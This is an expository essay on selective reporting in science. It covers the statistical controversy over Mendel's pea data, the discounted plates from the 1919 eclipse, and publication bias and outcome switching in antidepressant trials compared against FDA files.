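Mendel grew his peas in a monastery garden at Brünn, now Brno, from 1856 to 1863. He studied seven traits that each had two easily distinguished forms, such as round or wrinkled seeds and long or short stems. For each trait he crossed plants that bred true for one form with plants that bred true for the other. All the hybrid offspring showed the same form, which he called dominant. When the hybrids fertilised themselves, the other, recessive form reappeared in about a quarter of their offspring.

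In modern terms, each plant has two copies of a factor for the trait, one from each parent. A hybrid has a dominant copy, $A$, and a recessive copy, $a$, and passes on one of them at random. Its offspring are therefore equally likely to be $AA$, $Aa$, $aA$ or $aa$. The first three look dominant, which gives a ratio of 3 to 1. Franklin (2008), in *The Mendel-Fisher Controversy*, sets out Mendel's counts:

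| Trait | Dominant | Recessive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed shape | 5,474 | 1,850 | 2.96 |
| Seed colour | 6,022 | 2,001 | 3.01 |
| Seed-coat colour | 705 | 224 | 3.15 |
| Pod shape | 882 | 299 | 2.95 |
| Pod colour | 428 | 152 | 2.82 |
| Flower position | 651 | 207 | 3.14 |
| Stem length | 787 | 277 | 2.84 |

Plants that look dominant should include two hybrids for every pure $AA$ plant. The two kinds look the same, so Mendel had to grow their offspring to tell them apart. For each of the five traits that show only in a grown plant, he took 100 dominant-looking plants and raised ten offspring from each. He classed the parent as pure if all ten looked dominant, and otherwise as a hybrid.

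The batch for pod colour gave 60 hybrids and 40 pure plants, which Mendel thought too far from 2 to 1. He repeated the experiment, got 65 to 35, and published both results. The six batches together gave 399 hybrids and 201 pure plants.

Mendel knew early on what ratios to expect. Franklin points out that seed shape and colour show in the seeds themselves, so Mendel could see the ratios for these traits before he had grown the plants he needed to observe the others.

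### Weldon's suspicion

The Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon noticed the problem in 1901, a year after botanists rediscovered Mendel's paper. He calculated the "probable error" of each result, a margin around the expected number that should contain half of all results. Mendel's expected number of round seeds was 5,493, with a probable error of 25, so his count of 5,474 was just inside the range. But almost all his other single-trait results were inside their ranges too. Weldon put the odds against such good agreement at 16 to 1 for the single-trait crosses and 20 to 1 for a cross involving three traits.

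In *Mendel the fraud?*, Radick (2022) quotes the letters in which Weldon tried to make sense of this. In one he called Mendel "either a black liar, or a wonderful man". A few days later he thought that Mendel had "cooked his figures" but was substantially right, at least for some varieties of pea. Fisher repeated the 16-to-1 figure in a 1911 student talk, without mentioning Weldon, and suggested that Mendel had either been lucky or unconsciously classified doubtful plants in the way that suited him.

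### The chi-squared test

By 1936 Fisher had a better method for combining all the experiments. The chi-squared statistic measures how far a set of counts lies from what a theory predicts:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

For seed shape, Mendel had 19 too few round seeds and 19 too many wrinkled ones, so

$$\chi^2=\frac{19^2}{5493}+\frac{19^2}{1831}\approx 0.26$$

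Once we know how many of the 7,324 seeds are round, we also know how many are wrinkled. This comparison therefore has one degree of freedom, meaning one count that is free to vary. If the theory is right, chance adds about 1 to chi-squared for each degree of freedom.

Scientists usually worry about large chi-squared values, which mean that the theory fits the data badly. But a very small value is suspicious too, because data vary randomly even when the theory is correct. Suppose someone says she tossed a fair coin 1,000 times on each of ten days and got between 498 and 502 heads every day. No single day's result would be surprising, but the chance of getting all ten is about one in a billion.

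Because chi-squared values from separate experiments add up, Fisher could test all of Mendel's data at once:

| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | Chi-squared | Chance of a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 0.74 |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| Egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.9987 |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 | 0.95 |
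| Counts for single plants | 20 | 12.49 | 0.90 |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 | 0.99993 |

The chi-squared total should have been about 84, with a standard deviation of 13, but it was less than 42. Fisher calculated that a fit this close would occur only 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated Mendel's experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000.

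The p-values show the same pattern. Pires and Branco divided the data into 84 two-way comparisons, following the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, and listed a p-value for each. If the theory is right, about eight of the 84 p-values should be below 0.1, but the smallest is 0.114.

Neither figure is the probability that Mendel's data were honest. Fisher's calculation assumes that Mendel's ratios are correct, that each seed or plant is independent of the others, and that Mendel reported everything he counted, or at least a fair sample. A very small total is a good reason to think that one of these assumptions is false and that something besides chance affected the numbers. We can't tell from the total which assumption failed, who was responsible, or whether they acted knowingly.

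### Agreement with the wrong number

Fisher found a second problem in the test for hybrids. Each offspring of a hybrid has a three-in-four chance of looking dominant, so the chance that all ten do is

$$0.75^{10}\approx 0.0563$$

Mendel would have classed these hybrids as pure. Of his 600 plants, about 400 should have been hybrids, and about 22.5 of those should have passed as pure. He should therefore have counted about 377.5 hybrids, but he reported 399, close to the 400 he expected.

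The standard deviation of such a count is about 11.8, so 399 is 1.8 standard deviations too high. A count at least that high would occur by chance about once in 29 trials. The count was also too high in the three-trait experiment, where Mendel tested 473 plants. The correct expectation was about 298 hybrids, Mendel would have expected 315, and he reported 321. Fisher put the chance of both deviations together at 1 in 444.

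These odds are much less extreme than 7 in 100,000, but they are harder to explain innocently. If Mendel had simply been lucky, or if peas varied less than coin tosses do, his first count should have been close to 377.5. For it to be close to 400, something had to depend on what Mendel believed. Across the two experiments he reported 720 hybrids among 1,073 plants. That total is about 58 times as probable if each plant's chance of counting as a hybrid was two in three, as Mendel assumed, as it is under the correct chance of 0.629. For the first experiment's 600 plants alone, the ratio is only about 5.

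The separate batches of 100 also vary about as much as we would expect, with 60, 64, 65, 67, 71 and 72 hybrids. If somebody adjusted these numbers, they didn't force every batch to the expected 67.

### Objections to Fisher's assumptions

Fisher's second argument depends on how many offspring Mendel grew from each plant. Mendel wrote that he sowed ten seeds from each of the 600 plants, but he didn't say how many he sowed from each of the other 473. If he had grown 15 per plant, only about 5 of the 400 hybrids would have passed as pure, and the discrepancy would almost disappear. Fisher thought this unlikely because even ten per plant would have made the three-trait experiment larger than any Mendel had done before. Some seeds also failed, and in the two-trait experiment only 529 of the 556 grew into mature plants. If Mendel sowed exactly ten seeds from each plant and one of the ten failed,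 about 30 hybrids would have passed as pure, which makes the discrepancy worse.

Mendel might also have picked the largest plants to test, which would have favoured hybrids if they were larger. Fisher considered this but pointed out that Mendel tested every plant in the three-trait experiment, where the discrepancy was bigger.

Geneticists also asked whether the way pea pollen forms might make the ratios unusually regular. George Beadle and Alfred Sturtevant concluded that this would improve the fit, but not by enough to explain Mendel's results. According to the 2022 review *Mendel*, a pea geneticist later collected counts that other researchers had published since 1927, and those counts rule out this explanation. The explanation also wouldn't have accounted for the agreement with 400.

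Pea geneticists still disagree about Mendel's numbers. In *Mendel's pea crosses*, Ellis, Hofer, Swain and colleagues (2019) object to Fisher's treatment of the 2:1 ratios and call statistical criticism of Mendel's data "pernicious". They also acknowledge that Edwards's 1986 reanalysis of the data essentially upheld Fisher's finding.

### An assistant who knew the answer

Fisher concluded that the data of most of the experiments "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations". He suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel. In a letter, Fisher imagined that the assistant had watched Mendel grow 1,000 extra plants to repeat the pod-colour batch and had decided not to upset him again.

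This explains both of Fisher's findings, because an assistant would have aimed for the ratio Mendel wanted, whether or not it was correct. It also fits Fisher's reconstruction of the dates. The results from before 1863 fit only slightly too well, but a fit as close as the one in 1863 would hardly occur once in 2,000 trials. By then, anyone working in the garden could have learned the expected ratios.

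But so had Mendel, and the numbers would look the same whichever of them had changed the counts. No other evidence shows that an assistant did it. People can also offer this excuse for almost any suspicious data. In 1954 the botanist Conway Zirkle rejected it in the case of Paul Kammerer, a biologist accused of faking evidence that toads inherit acquired traits. Ten years later Zirkle wondered whether "the good Father Mendel" had left out a few unusual ratios, and added that Mendel might never have discovered his laws if his ratios had been less good.

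### Stopping the count at the right moment

The Czech biologist Jaroslav Kříženecký thought Mendel stopped scoring peas once he had confirmed the ratio he expected. Statisticians call this optional stopping. Every count can be correct, but the researcher looks at the results to decide when to stop.

Mendel's own figures show how choosing when to stop counting can improve the fit. He printed the seed counts for ten individual plants in the seed-shape experiment. After five plants the running total was 147 round seeds to 48 wrinkled, a ratio of 3.06, and after ten it was 336 to 101, a ratio of 3.33. Stopping after the fifth plant gives a chi-squared of about 0.015, compared with 0.83 after the tenth. The running ratio often passes close to its true value as it fluctuates, so an observer who is free to choose when to stop can wait until it does.

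Optional stopping is a less convincing explanation for the data as a whole. Mendel fixed the batches in the 2:1 tests at 100 plants, so he couldn't stop them early. The closest fit came from the experiments on egg and pollen cells. In four of the five, he fertilised every flower on three plants for each cross, and in the first experiment he sowed all 98 seeds he obtained. He also wrote that it was necessary to observe every member of each generation "without exception". Pires and Branco take this as evidence that he understood the danger of incomplete counts.

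### Repeating an experiment and reporting the better run

Pires and Branco propose a model with a different kind of selection, in which Mendel repeated any experiment whose results deviated too far from his theory and published whichever of the two runs fitted better. They count a deviation as too large when its p-value is below some threshold $\alpha$, although Mendel would have judged it by eye.

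If the theory is correct, p-values from unselected experiments are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the model, a p-value of $x$ or less can appear in print in two ways. If $x$ is below the threshold, both runs must have given $x$ or less. If it is above, the first run may also have been good enough to keep. The proportion of published p-values that are no greater than $x$ is therefore

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}x^2 & \text{if } x\le\alpha\\ (1+\alpha)x-\alpha & \text{if } x>\alpha\end{cases}$$

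The threshold that fits Mendel's data best is about 0.2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.36. At 0.2, each comparison contributes an average of about 0.52 to chi-squared, instead of 1. The expected total for 84 comparisons is then about 43, and the observed total, calculated in the same way, is 41.3. If Mendel habitually repeated the experiments that gave the worst fifth of his results, that would therefore be enough to explain the close fit, without anyone changing the counts.

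Edwards and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had both concluded that somebody adjusted Mendel's results, because the pattern didn't look as though Mendel had only left out bad results. But in Pires and Branco's model, he replaces a bad result with the result of a second attempt, and they found that their simulated data had much the same pattern as Mendel's.

The model is harder to reconcile with how Mendel worked. Of the 84 comparisons, 26 come from the three-trait experiment, and he couldn't have repeated one of them without growing the whole experiment again. He said this experiment took more time and trouble than any other. Even if he had grown it twice and published the better run, he would have had only about a 10% chance of such a good fit, compared with 5% for a single run. In the one case where we know he repeated an experiment, he published both results. The model also explains only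 part of the 2:1 discrepancy. Applied to each batch of 100 plants with a threshold of 0.2, it would raise the expected number of hybrids from 377.5 to about 387, less than halfway to 399.

Mendel did leave out other data. He mentioned several further experiments without giving figures, including one on the length of flower stalks that he called only fairly satisfactory. The tribute *MENDEL*, written for the 150th anniversary of his lectures, defends this sort of choice, arguing that he must have had more data than he printed and that he sorted his material to teach his audience, not to deceive it. A teacher may reasonably choose clear examples, but a reader who takes them for a complete record will think the evidence was tidier than it was.

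Mendel's theory was right, so selection could only make it look better supported than it was. Pires and Branco also asked whether the same habit could make a false theory look true. They considered a theory that predicts 50% when the real figure is 45%. With 100 observations per experiment, repeating the runs that fit poorly easily hides the error. This is harder with larger samples or bigger errors, but with enough repetitions a researcher can make any theory look correct.

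### Doubtful peas

Some peas are discoloured or slightly dented, and a person who hopes for a 3 to 1 ratio may classify the doubtful ones in the theory's favour. Fisher suggested this explanation as a student, and it doesn't require any missing experiments. In Mendel's first experiment, the expected number of round seeds was 5,493, and chance typically moves the count about 37 away from that. Switching the classification of only one seed in 200 would be enough to cancel a deviation of that size.

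The scorer would have to know whether the count was too high or too low, but anyone who kept a running total would know that. In 1936 Fisher accepted that this could happen with seeds but said it could not explain the experiments in which Mendel classified whole plants. Nobody would mistake a six-foot stem for a one-foot stem. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky suggested in 1967 that Mendel had discarded plants he thought were contaminated with foreign pollen, which could have happened in any of the experiments. If Mendel looked for contamination only when the numbers differed from what he expected, this would be the uneven checking described earlier.

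Only deliberate adjustment accounts for everything, but the case for it is weak because it could account for any set of numbers. Several milder habits could also have acted together. Mendel may have slightly favoured the ratios he expected when he scored doubtful seeds, discarded a few odd plants and left a disappointing experiment out of the paper.

### How geneticists treated Fisher's result

Fisher's paper caused no public controversy for almost thirty years. Teachers used his analysis to teach the chi-squared test. Radick argues that politics helped keep geneticists quiet. From 1948 the Soviet Union officially rejected Mendelian genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories, and Western geneticists didn't want to help Lysenko by discussing flaws in Mendel's data. They began to discuss the flaws openly around the centenary in 1965, when Lysenko's influence was fading. The story reached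 a wider public in the 1970s, along with news of other scientific frauds.

In 2008 Franklin, Edwards, Seidenfeld and two geneticists published a book intended to end the argument. They dismissed Fisher's other criticisms but accepted that the data fit too well. *Beyond the "Mendel-Fisher controversy"* (Radick, 2015) describes a similar consensus, that the data are improbably good but that this alone is not evidence of fraud. Radick has no doubt that Mendel was unconsciously biased when he scored his peas.

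Radick thinks that the argument about fraud has distracted people from Weldon's more important criticism. Weldon photographed peas in a continuous range of shades from green to yellow, and he doubted that two categories could describe them. Another breeder, Erich von Tschermak, recorded that 40 of about 400 hybrid seeds were not quite yellow, though Mendel would have called them all yellow. Weldon thought that a trait's dominance depended on a plant's ancestry and growing conditions, and that Mendel's categories concealed this. Radick later developed the argument into a book about how biology might have gone if Weldon had won. Endersby (2025), in his review *Gregory Radick, Disputed Inheritance*, calls the book's central claim provocative. If Weldon was right, no chi-squared test on Mendel's counts could have revealed the problem, because every pea had been sorted into one of two categories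 before it was counted.

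## The 1919 eclipse and the plates that were set aside

British astronomers photographed the total solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 to find out whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight and by how much. They announced that Einstein was right, which made him famous. One of their three telescopes had given a result much closer to a rival prediction based on Newton's law of gravity, but they gave it little weight. Historians and philosophers have argued since 1980 about whether they had good reason. Some of the photographs still exist and, unlike Mendel's peas, can be examined again.

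### The two predictions

Starlight that passes close to the Sun bends towards it, so the star appears slightly further from the Sun than it is. If light falls like ordinary matter and Newton's law holds, the angle is half the one that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts:

$$\delta_{\text{Newton}}=\frac{2GM}{c^2r}\qquad\qquad\delta_{\text{Einstein}}=\frac{4GM}{c^2r}$$

Here $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light and $r$ the ray's closest distance to the Sun's centre. At the edge of the Sun the angles are 0.87 and 1.75 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein predicted the smaller angle in 1911 and doubled it when his finished theory added the curvature of space. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* defends the name "Newtonian" for the smaller value, because Johann Georg von Soldner had published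 a similar one from Newtonian physics in 1804.

Stars so near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so the astronomers photographed them during one and compared the plates with photographs of the same stars taken at night, when the Sun was elsewhere. The closest star they could use was two solar radii from the Sun's centre, where Einstein's theory predicts a shift of only 0.88 arcseconds. That shift is about a fortieth of a millimetre on the best plates.

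### Three telescopes

Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson, from his observatory at Greenwich, took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. Arthur Eddington, the Cambridge astronomer who had done most to explain Einstein's theory in Britain, took one to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. Two of the three were "astrographic" telescopes, designed to photograph a wide area of sky. The third had a lens only 4 inches across, and the Sobral party brought it as an extra. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, reported these results:

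| Telescope | Plates used | Stars per plate | Images | Deflection at the Sun's edge | Probable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 7 of 8 | 7 | Good | 1.98″ | 0.12″ |
| Príncipe astrographic | 2 of 16 | 5 | Poor, taken through cloud | 1.61″ | 0.30″ |
| Sobral astrographic | 16 of 19 | 6 to 12 | Out of focus | 0.93″ | Not given |

A probable error is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the 4-inch result is about six standard deviations above Newton's value and 1.3 above Einstein's. The Príncipe result is close to Einstein's value but only 1.7 standard deviations from Newton's, so it could not have decided between them alone.

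### Focus and scale

Each of the three telescopes lay still while a clockwork mirror reflected the stars into it. According to Simões, astronomers had doubts about the mirror of the Sobral astrographic telescope even before the eclipse. At three in the morning on 30 May, hours after the eclipse, the observers examined the first four plates from that telescope and recorded a serious change of focus. They blamed the Sun's heat for expanding the mirror unevenly and wrote, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." When they took the comparison plates in July, the telescope was back in focus, although nobody had adjusted it.

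Blurred images are hard to measure, but a change of scale could do more damage. If the heat had also magnified the picture slightly, every star would have appeared further from the centre, regardless of gravity. Magnification shifts the stars furthest from the centre most, whereas gravity shifts the nearest ones most, so sharp images of enough stars can separate the two effects. The Greenwich team had less information about the scale because they measured the blurred plates only from north to south, thinking the other direction would add little.

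The 16 plates together gave them one equation for two unknowns:

$$\alpha+0.24\,e=0.0435$$

The deflection is $\alpha$ and the change of scale is $e$, both expressed in turns of the measuring screw at a fixed distance from the Sun. One turn of $\alpha$ corresponds to about 39 seconds of arc at the Sun's edge. The team estimated $e$ from the plates as 0.082, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.024 and the deflection 0.93 seconds. But the atmosphere and the Earth's motion should have produced an $e$ of only 0.020. If nothing else changed the scale, $\alpha$ is about 0.039 and the deflection is 1.52 seconds, much closer to Einstein's value.

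The low result therefore requires the mirror to have magnified the image by about one part in 4,000, as well as spoiling the focus. Dyson's data sheets show his team understood this, according to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019). In print, Dyson and colleagues said they could not tell whether the heat had changed the scale or only blurred the images. They published both figures but used 0.93 in their conclusions, and commented that it deserved little weight.

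### The charge against Eddington

Earman and Glymour argued in *Relativity and Eclipses* (1980) that the astronomers had no clear reason to reject the Sobral astrographic plates while keeping those from Príncipe. The Sobral plates showed more stars and had slightly better images. W. W. Campbell, director of the Lick Observatory in California, had made the same objection in 1923, remarking that "the logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear".

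Eddington had tried to answer it in the official report. He had photographed a second group of stars, far from the Sun, both at Príncipe and at Oxford, where his comparison plates came from, and this gave him an independent measure of the change of scale. The temperature on the island hardly varied, and cloud had kept the Sun off his mirror, so he thought he could safely apply the same scale to the eclipse plates. The two predictions then differed by 0.6 arcseconds in the relative positions of the stars. With an unknown scale, as at Sobral, they differed by only about 0.3. Earman and Glymour accepted that the independent scale was an advantage, but saw no reason to think the Sobral plates less reliable, since the Príncipe images were even more blurred.

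Part of their statistical argument compares two different quantities. They give standard deviations of 0.44 seconds for Príncipe and 0.48 for the Sobral astrographic, and conclude that the two sets deserve about equal weight. But 0.44 is the uncertainty of Eddington's final average, while 0.48 is the spread of 18 separate measurements, whose average has an uncertainty of only about 0.11. Judged by random error alone, the rejected astrographic plates were the most precise of the three sets. An average weighted by random error would have been about 1.2 seconds, which matches neither prediction.

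The two Sobral telescopes photographed the same eclipse from the same place, but their results differ by about five times their combined uncertainty. Random error can't plausibly explain that, so at least one telescope had a systematic fault, and averaging the results would not have removed it. The astronomers had to decide which telescope to distrust, and only one of the two had visibly malfunctioned.

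Earman and Glymour also criticise how the astronomers presented the results. Dyson and Eddington usually described the eclipse as a choice between no deflection, Newton's value and Einstein's. Among those three, 1.98 seconds clearly favours Einstein. If other values are possible, it is rather high. If Einstein's value were correct, chance would produce an average that high only about one time in ten. Physicists later proposed alternatives that fitted better, including an adjusted version of an old law of gravitation that gave 2.0 seconds. Few people took that one seriously.

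They also accuse Eddington of never mentioning the Sobral astrographic result in his books. This goes too far, because his popular book *Space, Time and Gravitation*, published in 1920, says that these plates pointed to the Newtonian value. But he did select evidence in the preface he wrote that year for a new edition of his report on relativity. It gives only 1.98 and 1.61, and omits the astrographic result, which the official paper had reported but discounted.

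Eddington had motives for wanting Einstein to be right. He already believed the theory, and as a Quaker and pacifist he hoped that a British confirmation of a German scientist's work would help reconcile the two countries' scientists after the war. In their 1993 book *The Golem*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch used Earman and Glymour's study to argue that the observations could not settle the question by themselves, because the astronomers used the theory to judge which observations to trust, then used those observations to support the theory. Collins and Pinch did not accuse Eddington of fudging, but later popular accounts were less careful, and some of their readers concluded that he had faked his results.

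### Who set the plates aside

Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, replied that Eddington did not make the decision. From September 1919, Davidson and his colleague Herbert Furner measured the Sobral plates at Greenwich under Dyson's direction, while Eddington worked on his own plates in Cambridge. The decision to take the 4-inch result as "the result of the Sobral expedition" appears on the Greenwich data sheets, apparently in Dyson's handwriting.

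On 3 October Eddington thanked Dyson for sending the measurements from the 4-inch telescope. He was glad they gave the full deflection "not only because of theory", but also because he had been unable to reconcile his Príncipe plates with the smaller value. Evidently he already knew about the low astrographic result and was learning the 4-inch result by post.

Dyson had no obvious reason to favour Einstein. He had thought the theory too good to be true, and in March 1920 he told an American astronomer that the result "was contrary to my expectations". He included the bad plates in his first draft of the paper. He combined the two Sobral results, giving the 4-inch far more weight, and pointed out that the average of 1.83 was very close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth". His wording shows that he believed Einstein's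 prediction, but he was arguing against a calculation that would have improved the agreement with it.

*The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) agrees that the two teams analysed their plates separately and that Dyson's team made the choice. It also quotes the philosopher Samuel Schindler, who thinks Kennefick's defence fails against Earman and Glymour's critique. Kennefick has a good answer to the claim that Eddington's preferences decided which Sobral plates counted, but less of an answer to Campbell's objection, which would apply whoever had made the decision. He accepts that bias may have made Eddington keen to get a result from Príncipe plates that another astronomer might have thrown away.

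### The plates measured again

The Sobral plates stayed in the Greenwich observatory's collection. In 1979, the centenary of Einstein's birth, astronomers there measured them again with a modern machine and analysed the positions by computer. Geoffrey Harvey reported that the 4-inch plates now gave 1.90 ± 0.11 seconds, compared with 1.98 in 1919, and the astrographic plates gave 1.55 ± 0.34, compared with 0.93. The Príncipe plates appear to be lost.

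The new astrographic value differs from Einstein's prediction by 0.6 times its stated error and from Newton's by twice its stated error. It is very close to the 1.52 the Greenwich team obtained by assuming that the mirror hadn't changed the scale. They had probably overestimated the change of scale, and so underestimated the deflection. The new value's error is three times that of the 4-inch plates, which also supports the team's decision to give the astrographic plates little weight.

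We have to judge whether Dyson was justified in discounting the plates by what he knew in 1919. The 1979 measurements can't settle this, because they would have come out the same even if he had rejected the plates simply because he disliked the number. The astronomers of 1979 also had expectations, since radio measurements had already confirmed Einstein's value to about 1%.

### Three questions for testing a discount

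The observers recorded the loss of focus about three months before anybody at Greenwich measured the plates, so they cannot have invented it to explain away a low result. But they didn't mention the scale in their note, and nobody decided in advance how bad the images had to be for the team to disregard them. In *Space, Time and Gravitation*, Eddington admitted that it was not clear at first whether the damage was serious enough to invalidate the result. After seeing the results from both telescopes, the Greenwich team decided that it was.

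We can't test whether the same fault would have counted against a welcome result in 1919, but we can look at how the same people treated similar faults elsewhere. Eddington kept his own blurred plates, which agreed with Einstein, although he gave reasons for trusting their scale. He also ignored a third Príncipe plate that gave 2.90 arcseconds, because it lacked a star he needed. Dyson's case is easier to defend, because he had expected the opposite result and still preferred the telescope with the better images. As the earlier example of the faulty instrument showed, it can be rational to suspect an instrument partly because its reading is surprising, but the visible loss of focus was a reason for doubt that did not depend on the reading.

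Earman and Glymour describe a worse failure in measurements of the slight reddening of sunlight that Einstein had also predicted. Before 1919 nobody claimed to have found a reddening of the predicted size. Within a year of the eclipse announcement, several researchers had. Earman and Glymour argue that these researchers got their results by discarding much of the data, partly because the eclipse had convinced them that the theory was true.

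Dyson and colleagues printed the measurements from each astrographic plate, including the ones they discounted, and offered photographic prints to astronomers who wanted to check the quality of the images. As a result, later critics could calculate the spread for themselves, and researchers could measure the plates again sixty years later.

In July 1919 Campbell told British astronomers that, in his opinion, the Lick Observatory's plates from the 1918 eclipse ruled out Einstein's value. His colleague Heber Curtis, a firm opponent of relativity, had measured the plates and wanted to publish, although he thought the results indecisive. Campbell later found that the images were doubled and distorted and that Curtis's calculations were full of mistakes. He had good reasons to distrust the plates, but he never published the measurements. Curtis's figures survive in a letter to Campbell, which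 Earman and Glymour printed in 1980.

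## Antidepressant trials compared with the regulator's files

Campbell could leave the 1918 eclipse measurements unpublished because nobody else had a right to see them. Drug companies can also keep disappointing trials out of the journals, but not out of the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants approval for a new drug has to give the FDA the plan for each trial in advance and the results afterwards. The plan names a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeded. FDA statisticians then reanalyse the raw data. Anyone who obtains these files can compare the companies' results with what doctors could read in the journals.

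The comparison measures publication bias, the tendency for a study's results to affect whether it is published. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance. Publication bias is selection by a whole field, and it can mislead readers even if every published article is accurate.

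### 74 trials and 51 articles

Rosenthal also co-wrote the best-known comparison, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). The team obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the company if they found none.

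| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The questionable group includes trials that missed their primary outcome but had significant results on several secondary ones. A doctor who read all 51 articles would have found 48 positive trials, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51%.

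Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which they calculated by dividing the difference between the drug and placebo groups' averages by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

Missing trials account for only part of this difference. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect size of 0.37 and the unpublished trials 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the published trials raised it further, to 0.41.

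All 12 drugs still did better than placebo when the team combined all the trials of each. As with Mendel's peas, the favoured explanation was right but looked better supported than it was. A negative trial doesn't mean that a drug is useless. If the true effect is 0.31, a trial that splits 150 patients (roughly the typical number) equally between drug and placebo has a power, or probability of a significant result, slightly below one half. The FDA's 38 positive trials out of 74 are about what we would expect from drugs that work modestly well.

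The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. According to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*, the editor of the journal that published the study said it had been trying since 2002 to publish more negative results. Some companies answered that they post results on their own websites, Medical News Today reports. The count of 23 unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because the team ignored articles that covered several trials.

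Another possible defence is that the missing trials were too flawed to publish. Badly run trials do tend to miss real effects, so honest decisions about quality would still leave some imbalance. But companies failed to publish 22 of the 36 trials that were not positive and only one of the 38 positive trials. Turner and colleagues replied that well-funded companies had designed these trials to international guidelines, and that the patients who took part deserved a public explanation.

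### Outcome switching

The 11 articles whose conclusions conflicted with the FDA's are examples of outcome switching, in which researchers replace the planned primary outcome with another after seeing the results. In each trial, the primary outcome was not significant, and the article presented a different, positive result as the main one. Two articles still reported the original outcome, but less prominently, and the other nine left it out.

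Measuring several outcomes makes a false positive more likely, as repeated analyses of pure noise do. The increase is smaller when the outcomes overlap, as they do in a depression trial. Turner and colleagues argued that choosing one outcome in advance keeps the false positive rate at 5%. They did not claim that the outcomes agreed with the FDA were always the best ones.

Outcome switching is a form of p-hacking, the practice of trying several outcomes, exclusions or analyses and reporting only those that give a significant result. Like the uneven checking described earlier, it needn't be dishonest.

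### What changed with newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, seven appeared as negative. This was 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 trials in 37, although the 2008 paper had counted 3 in 36.)

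Six of the remaining eight trials were never published, including five of a single drug, vilazodone. The last two appeared only in an article that pooled them and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's results for the same two trials, they found an effect of only 0.10, with a p-value of 0.27. The planned analysis treated each dropout's last score as the final one. The article instead estimated the missing scores statistically, a method many statisticians prefer. It didn't mention that the two trials had separately produced non-significant results until the fifth page of its results section.

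The average effect of the newer drugs was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. The gap had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, and the team found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs. When the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the overall gap disappeared. That result is only partly reassuring, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials.

Between the approvals of the two sets of drugs, medical journals began requiring trials to be registered in a public database before they started, and a 2007 US law made registration and the reporting of results compulsory. These rules probably helped, but Turner and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of lawsuits and bad publicity. Enforcement was weak, and by the time of the update the US government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

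### Funnel plots

Most fields have no regulator's file to compare with the journals, so researchers look for signs of selection in the published results. The oldest method in common use is the funnel plot. Each study is a point, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies should lie close together at the top and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, in the shape of an upside-down funnel. If researchers have not published small studies with weak results, one bottom corner is empty.

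If the true effect is 0.31 and only significant results are published, a trial with 40 patients needs an estimate of at least 0.62 to be significant, and the published trials of that size will average about 0.79. A trial with 400 patients needs an estimate of only 0.20, and the published ones will average about 0.33. Smaller published trials therefore tend to show larger effects. Egger's test, often used with the funnel plot, checks whether this trend is stronger than chance would produce.

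But small studies can show larger effects for reasons other than selective reporting, such as sicker patients or more careful supervision of the treatment. And with only ten or so studies, a funnel plot can look lopsided by chance.

The antidepressant trials offer a rare chance to test funnel plots on a literature where we already know that publication was selective. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots of Turner's published results for each of the 12 drugs, and none is visibly asymmetrical. This is probably because the trials were similar in size, with a median of 153 patients in the published ones and 146 in the unpublished ones. When studies are about the same size, selection raises all their estimates by a similar amount, which moves the whole funnel sideways without making it asymmetrical.

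### The excess-significance test

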